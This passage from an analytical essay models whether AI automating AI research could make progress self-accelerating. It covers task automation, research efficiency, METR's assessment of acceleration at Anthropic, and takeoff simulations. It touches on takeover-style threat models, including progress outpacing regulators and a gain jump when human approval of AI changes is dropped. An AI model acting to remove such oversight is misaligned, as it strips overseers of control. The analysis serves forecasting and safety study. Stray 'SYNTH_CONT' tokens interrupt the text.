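Whether the transition is smooth or sharp depends on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. If AI learns another 10% of the original tasks each year, research reaches twice its original speed after five years, five times after eight, and ten times after nine. In the tenth year, human work stops limiting research speed. If AI instead automates half of the remaining human work each year, research speed doubles every year and never jumps.

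Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a reason to expect the smoother pattern. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, METR's time horizon, and that the amount of work in longer tasks falls off as a power law. Each doubling of the time horizon then removes the same proportion of the remaining human work. He estimates that proportion at about 60 per cent from the lengths of 96 METR test tasks, though his range for the power law implies anything from 30 to 73 per cent.

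Under this assumption, some human work always remains, and there is no final task whose automation changes everything. But tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Deciding which project to abandon may take little time, yet AI might be unable to do it well for years and then suddenly become able to when it acquires better judgement. That judgement would be a missing part of the kind Yudkowsky described.

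So far, no task can replace another. Real laboratories have some flexibility, and might make up for a shortage of good ideas by testing the available ones more thoroughly. Tadepalli's formula for the greatest possible research effort allows for this:

maximum research effort = L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The formula gives the same speedups as before at σ = 0 and squares them at σ = 0.5. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

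| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum, σ = 0 | Maximum, σ = 0.5 | Maximum, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

These are multiples of the research effort that people could supply alone. If λ is below one, progress speeds up by less than these multiples. With λ at 0.5, for example, ten times the effort makes progress about three times as fast. Easier substitution increases the early help, as Christiano would expect, but it increases the late help more. Going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies the maximum by 10 in the rigid case and by 100 when σ is 0.5.

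### More tasks or more workers

The largest of these figures are possible only with an unlimited supply of AI labour. A real laboratory has a fixed number of chips, and each chip can do only so much work. With σ at 0.5, Tadepalli's model gives these multiples when AI labour is limited:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
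|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 10,000 |

If a laboratory has ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to its research effort. It has 11 units of labour, ten from AI and one from people, and its research effort can't exceed 11 however it divides the work. At 99 per cent, the AI labour is spread so thinly that the laboratory would do better if people went back to helping with some of the tasks AI can do.

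This explains why Tadepalli finds that wider capability can't sustain acceleration without greater efficiency. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip gets done. If AI learns new tasks but each chip does no more work than before, the laboratory has the same number of AI researchers spread over more jobs. Ideas also get harder to find, so the laboratory's growth rate falls. Rising efficiency has the same role as population growth in older economic models, because it adds researchers.

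Efficiency can't sustain acceleration on its own either. In the 50 per cent row, raising AI labour from ten times human labour to infinity increases research effort only from 3.6 to 4, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks.

In the model, θ tends in the long run towards one or μ/(1−σ), whichever is smaller, where μ is the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. At σ = 0.5, θ tends towards one if μ is at least 0.5, which means that the human share at least halves each time efficiency quadruples. If the share shrinks more slowly, human labour limits the loop and θ tends towards a value below one. If it shrinks faster, AI labour becomes the limit and θ still tends towards one.

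The finding is limited by Tadepalli's definition of capability, which counts only new tasks. He classes an AI that writes better code for the same cost, or chooses research directions better than any human, as more efficient. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. So the result doesn't imply that smarter AI must also become cheaper to run to accelerate research.

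Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit. He estimates the long-run gain that each would allow if the other were no obstacle. For capability, the estimate is 3.45. For efficiency, he divides growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. He repeats the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of these draws, and both estimates exceed one in 49 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

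The data are too rough to support such a small margin. The figure of 0.92 combines four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Tadepalli's main source also covers a different period from his staff figures. Using only the lowest estimate would reduce 1.07 to about 0.1, and using only the highest would raise it to about 1.4. He calculates that knowing the true growth of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both limits exceed one. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could lower the gain further.

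The balance between capability and efficiency also affects what happens when AI takes over the last human tasks. Christiano argued that people would by then be improving output only modestly, so removing them would cause no jump. This holds with σ at 0.5 and 1,000 times as much AI labour as human labour. Going from 99 to 100 per cent of tasks automated then raises research effort by 8 per cent, from 926 to 1,001. With a million times as much AI labour, the same step raises it about 100-fold, because the tasks still done by people had been severely limiting research effort.

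A sharp break at full automation therefore requires a large surplus of AI labour, held back by a few tasks that are hard to automate. If efficiency is the tighter limit, as Tadepalli's estimates suggest, the surplus should stay small. If AI becomes very cheap to run while one or two essential tasks still need people, automating those last tasks could make the growth rate jump.

### Unity gain before full automation

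Because G = rθ, the loop can pass unity gain before full automation if r is above one. With an r of 1.5, the crossing comes when θ reaches about 0.67. If AI then took over the rest of the research and θ rose to one, the gain would continue from 1 to 1.5, and nothing special has to happen at full automation. (With an r below one, as noted earlier, even full automation isn't enough unless θ rises above one.)

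Tadepalli's formula, again with σ at 0.5, gives the share of tasks AI would be able to do when θ reaches 0.67. This assumes that better algorithms increase the amount of AI labour but not the share of tasks it can do.

| AI labour relative to human labour | Share of tasks AI can do at the crossing | Research effort at the crossing, relative to people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67% | 3 times |
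| 10 times | 82% | 10 times |
| 100 times | 93% | 76 times |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 700 times |

More AI labour moves the crossing closer to full automation, because the remaining human tasks become a tighter bottleneck and extra AI labour adds less. If there is less than twice as much AI labour as human labour, θ can't reach 0.67 in this way.

The last column supports Christiano's view. In every row, AI that still needs people has at least tripled research effort before the loop passes unity gain. A laboratory would have plenty of evidence that AI was speeding up its research, even if it couldn't tell exactly when the loop passed that point.

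However, better algorithms may also let AI do new tasks. While AI labour is plentiful, each task it takes over lets people concentrate on fewer bottlenecks, which raises θ. The crossing could then come earlier, at a smaller speedup, although it would last only if efficiency kept up. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but acceleration can still sustain itself indefinitely.

### Can friction keep the loop gradual?

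In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to AI development without setting off a runaway. He says a runaway requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress look more linear than exponential.

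One source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Tools such as Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch let AI agents run training experiments on their own to reduce a single measure of error. But a model with lower error isn't always more useful to its users. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out for their ability to make many ideas work together, which requires balancing many measures at once. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

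In the formulas, this friction keeps θ low, while repeated work and growing complexity lower r. So Lambert gives real reasons why the loop might stay below unity. His point about the last few per cent also matches the arithmetic, in which most of the potential speedup comes from automating the last tasks.

But his conditions for a runaway are stricter than the formulas require. The loop doesn't have to be closed, since people can still be doing essential work when θ reaches 0.67. It can also lose efficiency on every pass. Suppose r is 1.5 and θ would be one without friction. If friction wastes a quarter of AI's contribution, the gain is still about 1.13. If it wastes 40 per cent, the gain is 0.9 and growth slows at fixed inputs. Lambert's argument therefore needs an estimate of the losses, because showing that they exist isn't enough.

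These losses might not need to be large to bring the gain below one. If the gain without them were only 1.07, as in Tadepalli's central estimate, a loss of 7 per cent would be enough. But estimates based on past research already include much of the waste in human laboratories, so subtracting all of Lambert's friction from them would count some of that waste twice.

His strongest point is that losses grow as laboratories add more compute and agents, which keeps lowering the gain, whereas a constant loss would lower it only once. If friction wasted 10 per cent of AI's contribution at first and 40 per cent after efficiency had risen 100-fold, a loop that would otherwise have a gain of 1.5 would start at 1.35 and end at 0.9. Acceleration would be self-sustaining at first but would stop being so once the gain fell below 1.

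Whether progress looks like a straight line depends on the scale. If outside inputs grow steadily and the gain is below one, efficiency eventually grows exponentially, which appears as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Feedback could make that line much steeper without making it curve upwards indefinitely.

Friction can also make the transition more abrupt if it disappears suddenly. Christiano conceded this to Yudkowsky in 2021. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and one day became willing. Suppose a company with an r of 1.5 requires people to approve every change its AI proposes, and this halves θ from 0.8 to 0.4, giving a gain of 0.6. If the company then drops the requirement in response to a competitor's progress, its gain immediately doubles to 1.2, even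 though its AI hasn't changed.

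## How strong do measurements show the loop to be?

No AI company publishes the gain of its research loop, and none is likely to hold its inputs fixed to measure it. Researchers have had to infer the gain from how quickly a company's models improve and how much more its staff get done with AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest look so far at a working loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

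Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, but it saw their scores and the dates they became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can speed up research inside the company long before the public hears of it.

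METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which would make the older one about 15. If AECI points correspond to effective compute in the same way as Epoch's, a year's improvement is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in effective compute on the older trend and almost a 90-fold increase on the newer one.

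The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the drop. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

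Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Anthropic's August risk report gave a similar estimate, that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had lost some confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. According to Brinsa, the report's private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

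Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching its conclusion, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed, and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence may not be decisive, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to put it together.

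METR's analysis of bottlenecks is also redacted, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Only METR's conclusion is public. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but it doesn't show that the gain isn't falling. In the production function discussed earlier, a shortage of compute lowers θ well before it stops research from getting faster, so the gain could fall while every measure of speed still rises.

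### What else could have raised the pace

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If that figure is right, Anthropic's pace would still have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI's extra contribution. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on the cause. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas because AI sets them up. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

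Tadepalli's calculation, in which AI's own contribution was less than half, doesn't necessarily contradict METR's guess, because METR ruled out training compute, while Tadepalli also counts the compute that researchers use for experiments. If Anthropic bought more of that compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of the extra experiments too. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for a software-only loop, however, because with a fixed stock of chips the company couldn't have bought the extra compute.

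A new way of training models could also have caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering it. Few people credited AI coding agents for that acceleration, because the agents then weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025. The change that METR measured might therefore reflect the same improvement in training, made a year later at Anthropic.

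Epoch AI has found that a training method can have this effect. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its own acceleration. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires that Anthropic didn't use the method on a large scale until late 2025, which is possible but hard to check from outside.

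Figures for the whole industry can also mislead because they can accelerate even when no single company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. The frontier of AI capability can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it covers only one company.

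Even among Anthropic's models alone, a sudden jump can look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors, scored unusually well in early 2026. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but says the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well. The difference matters for the loop because Mythos can't have helped create itself, so a jump at Mythos would need another cause, such as its size or help from earlier models. If Mythos sped up research, the effect should appear in its successors, at least one generation time later.

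### Faster researchers and faster research

AI companies report much larger effects on their staff than on their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. All these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

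Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies a large effect. Suppose coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output, so that output is proportional to (code)^(1/3) × (other work)^(2/3). Eight times as much code then doubles the output, even if AI helps with nothing else. Kwa finds an increase of more than twofold in every model he tries, provided that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. That is a big assumption, because AI can write long programs with almost no effort. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

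Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines by asking people how much more they get done. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers said they got 1.4 to 2 times as much done. Anthropic's researchers said about four times as much with Mythos Preview. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

METR treats those polls as very loose evidence. When it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them down.

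People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Someone who finishes a program in a quarter of the time with AI might answer "four", even if programming takes up only a small part of their week. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition, under which AI is worth as much to the company as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post describes an effect that large as very unlikely.

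METR's estimate of a doubled pace and the much larger figures from staff could both be right, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which would be right if algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. She widens this to two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it.

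Better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as research labour. If the two are equally important, research effort is proportional to the square root of each, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, the necessary increase in labour is now about tenfold, which "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls.

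That agreement depends on labour and experiments being equally important. If labour had an exponent of one-third instead of a half, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would take 8 to 27 times as much labour, even before the easy ideas ran out. Cotra's argument shows that a large effect on individual researchers is compatible with a much smaller one on the models, but the polls aren't precise enough to confirm her figure.

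### From uplift to gain

Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to estimate the gain by multiplying three elasticities: the effect of research effort on efficiency (r), of efficiency on capability, and of capability on research effort.

They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability from past models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency at a given amount of training compute. They take r to be one, so 15 per cent more efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort in the long run. The loop therefore reaches unity gain if each extra point adds 15 per cent to research effort, as much as it took to produce. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached unity gain if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

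To estimate the uplift from each point, the calculation compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. It starts with no uplift, because when 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineering at all. It ends with the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4). That is less than the 15 per cent a point needed for unity, so the loop's gain is below one, at about 0.56.

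Several of these inputs are guesses. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" for the effect of capability on research effort, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. It also covers only the effect on people's labour, and research effort includes experiments too. If labour and experiments are equally important, a fourfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, and the gain falls to 0.28.

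The value of r matters just as much. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, with research effort still assumed to triple every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Extra research effort per point needed for unity gain | Gain if AI has doubled research effort | Gain if AI has quadrupled research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
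| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The gain passes one only if both the highest estimate of efficiency growth and the self-reported uplift are right. A gain below one is therefore the better guess for this period, but the tenfold estimate is hard to dismiss because it is the most recent of the four and covers all stages of development.

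The calculation also averages over more than a year, whereas the current gain depends on the effect of the latest point. Cunningham and colleagues expect this effect to be rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If AI raised research effort to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten of the 16 points, and then to four times that original level over the last six, the average would still be 9 per cent a point. But each of the last six points would have added about 18 per cent, which would already put the gain at about 1.06.

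However, a larger uplift doesn't by itself mean that the gain has risen. The 12-fold figure from October is for a more capable model than the fourfold figure. If that model scored 29 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 12-fold uplift would again work out to 9 per cent per point, and the gain would still be 0.56.

Company spending can also be used to estimate the effect of capability, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1 per cent times AI labour's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues combine this share with older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies of them. Those data imply that making a model one point better is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget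 on running AI, each point then adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the gain is between 0.1 and 0.2. If it spends half, the gain is between 0.49 and 0.98.

No company publishes AI labour's share of its research budget, and the data on how many copies a point of capability is worth come from models several generations old. By this method, though, the gain could rise quickly, because it grows with AI labour's share even if a point of capability is worth no more copies than before. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to AI coding suggests that AI labour's share of the budget is growing fast, although it probably started from a very low level.

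### What AI research agents still can't do

Tests of AI working alone help explain why the gain might still be low. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both the AI's research taste and how it carried out the work. Four attempts are too few to establish how often AI research fails.

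AI did better in *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and two colleagues that Cunningham and colleagues also cite. AI's ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with those of human researchers. But a highly rated idea may still fail when someone tests it, so the ratings don't show that AI could have finished the project.

Company tests show similarly uneven results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Models' judgement may be improving, though. When Anthropic compared decisions made by Claude models and human researchers during AI research, Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

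Even in programming, work can pass an automatic test without being useful. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by AI agents that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. Anthropic counts only code it has merged, which should exclude the worst of these failures, but benchmark scores such as AECI have no such check.

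These failures don't contradict the finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster. The tests measure AI working alone, whereas θ also includes what AI adds when people choose the questions and check the answers. A laboratory could get a lot of help from AI that would achieve little alone, but people's time would then limit the loop.

If AI were speeding up research generally, discoveries should also be arriving faster outside the AI companies. Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can check these records, and they count finished results instead of hours saved or lines of code written. But the counts can rise just because more people are searching. If twice as many people look for security flaws because AI has made it easy,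 the number of discoveries might double even though each search is no more productive. Also, records of mathematical discoveries measure what AI contributes to mathematics, which matters for the feedback loop only if the same abilities help with AI research.

### Why a doubled pace fits a gain on either side of one

Suppose that METR's central estimate is right, that AI caused the whole acceleration, and that the faster pace holds steady. The gain G then follows from the earlier formula, in which feedback multiplies progress by 1/(1−G). Doubled growth in efficiency would mean a gain of 0.5. With Cotra's adjustment for training compute, efficiency is growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, so the gain would be 0.6 to 0.67. This is close to the 0.56 from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

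But nobody knows whether the new pace is steady. In the earlier example of laboratories with steadily growing outside inputs, growth reaches 1.9 times its original rate after 3.0 years in the laboratory with a gain of 0.9, and after 2.2 years in the one with a gain of 1.1. An evaluator who measured each laboratory's growth at those times would get the same result, although growth would eventually level off in the first and keep accelerating in the second.

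METR's data can't yet separate these cases. METR compared a straight trend before October 2025 with another after it, and a year of scores from a few models isn't enough to tell whether the newer trend is straight or curving upwards. Mowshowitz recounts that estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic report to 1.7 in another, and then to 1.9 in METR's estimate. This doesn't show that the pace itself was rising, because METR's estimate included unreleased models that the earlier ones left out.

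Even a clear upward curve wouldn't be enough to show how strong the loop is, because Anthropic was hiring and adding chips throughout the period. An evaluator would have to subtract the effect of that growth, which requires knowing how much research each extra person or chip adds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating this simply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

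The more useful quantity is how much each improvement adds to the next one. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to measure it with randomised trials, in which half of a company's research teams could get a new model while the others kept the old one. If the new model scored three points higher and its users produced 30 per cent more research, each point would raise research output by about 9 per cent, and with r at one the gain would be about 0.57. If the next model scored another three points higher and raised output by a further 60 per cent, the gain would rise to about 1.02.

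The teams would have to share the company's compute fairly, or those with the better model might use up the chips the others needed. The trial would also have to run long enough to compare research results and not just code. A trial that met both conditions could show that the gain had approached one before the pace of new models visibly changed, because an improvement in research takes at least one generation time to show up in a finished model.

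## How fast could progress become after the crossing, and what would end it?

Even if the loop passes unity gain smoothly, progress could become too fast for people to respond to, because most of the change on an accelerating curve comes late. Chan and colleagues give an example in which AI does all AI research. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Efficiency rises about 13-fold in the first year and a further 30-fold in the next five months. The regulator described earlier needs eighteen months to write a rule, and by then efficiency would have risen well over a thousandfold. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would have risen only 16-fold in that time.

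This is a break in the fourth sense, on a curve that is smooth throughout.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

After about 17 months, progress in this example is ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. This assumes that research labour grows in proportion to efficiency (θ = 1), that neither compute nor data runs short, and that r stays at about 1.4, a value based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

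The result may be too slow because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, with no immediate speedup from replacing people with AI. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current systems.

The calculation also gets a faster speedup by assuming a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of research. For that to happen, researchers would have to help each other more than they duplicated each other's work. Loops with the same gain can accelerate at very different speeds depending on λ. If λ were 0.6 and r were still 1.4, the tenfold speedup would take about three years, and efficiency would have to rise about a millionfold to reach it, instead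 of about 360-fold.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's simulation, which Forethought published in August 2025, includes both an immediate speedup and a limit to how good software can become. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

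| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Gain at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Percentage rise in research speed from 1 per cent more labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Forethought calls the second input the returns to software research, but this input already accounts for the fixed stock of chips, so it corresponds to G. For example, an r of 2.4 and a θ of 0.5 would give the middle value.

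The range for the immediate speedup comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. Their answers implied that software progress would be about ten times as fast, while a simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower value for the middle of the range, in part because weaker AI would already have found some of the easier improvements.

Davidson and Houlden estimated how far AI software is from its limits by comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that AI able to replace researchers might take 10^28 to train. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. Further gains should be possible because brains get little data for their size, and even AI experts spend most of their lives learning other things. After allowing for uncertainty, they put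 the total possible gain between a factor of 10^6 and one of 10^16. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. Even the low end is more than a thousand times the 700-fold gain in GPT-2's training efficiency between 2019 and 2026.

As software approaches its limit, the gain falls steadily to zero. These are the resulting probabilities:

| Amount of progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
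|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 per cent, and warn against trusting the exact numbers. They assume that growing compute produced half of recent progress, so software alone would have to make six years of progress at its own usual rate to equal three years of progress at the recent overall rate.

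With every input at its middle value, the model's equations give a little over four years' worth of progress in the first year. Most of that comes from the immediate eightfold speedup from full automation. The gain starts at 1.2 and drops below one when software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. By then, self-sustaining acceleration has made progress only about 30 per cent faster, so the size of the initial speedup matters much more here than whether the gain is above one. Ten years of progress in one year is more likely if the gain starts high and the limits are far away.

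Progress can still become very fast after a gradual start. In one variant of the simulation, AI's help with research grows over five years instead of arriving all at once, and the chance of ten years' progress in a year rises to 32 per cent. Forethought attributes the increase to the variant's inputs, which include an earlier start, a higher gain and more room for improvement, so the result isn't evidence that a gradual transition is more explosive.

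All versions set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute to exactly one, so a shortage of experiments weakens the loop but never limits how fast it can go. If the elasticity is below one, as some of the evidence discussed earlier suggests, these probabilities are too high.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

The research equation reaches infinity at a finite date if G is constant and above one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instant, but an improvement takes time to pass around the loop. If each trip takes six months, only four trips fit into two years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the additions become.

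To reach infinity by a given date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many trips before then. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough to add up to a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. Generation times of 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, satisfy it because they add up to 12 months. If the generation times are instead six months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but too slowly, and their total grows without limit.

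The only other condition is that efficiency keeps rising without a ceiling. The improvements can be small. If each trip around the loop raised efficiency by 10 per cent and took half as long as the one before, starting from six months, efficiency would become infinite at month 12. But after eight trips it would have only about doubled, and the rest of the rise would have to happen in the last day and a half.

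A minimum generation time would prevent this. If no trip could take less than a day, efficiency would eventually grow by 10 per cent a day, doubling about once a week. That is far from infinite, but still too fast for almost any institution.

Growth can also be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. Suppose that each generation takes six months and that successive generations improve efficiency twofold, fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold. After two years, efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it never becomes infinite. Ord considers this kind of growth more likely than growth to infinity, because it seems very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

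He finds it plausible that progress would go through three stages. It would speed up while AI is shortening the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time can't fall any further, and level off as AI approaches some limit. In the terms used here, the gain is above one in the first stage, about one in the second and below one in the third.

None of this makes the loop safe. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

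### Waiting for training runs

The longest delay in a software-only loop is probably the training run, which can take three months or more for the largest models. If every generation needs a new run of that length, a company can complete at most four generations a year.

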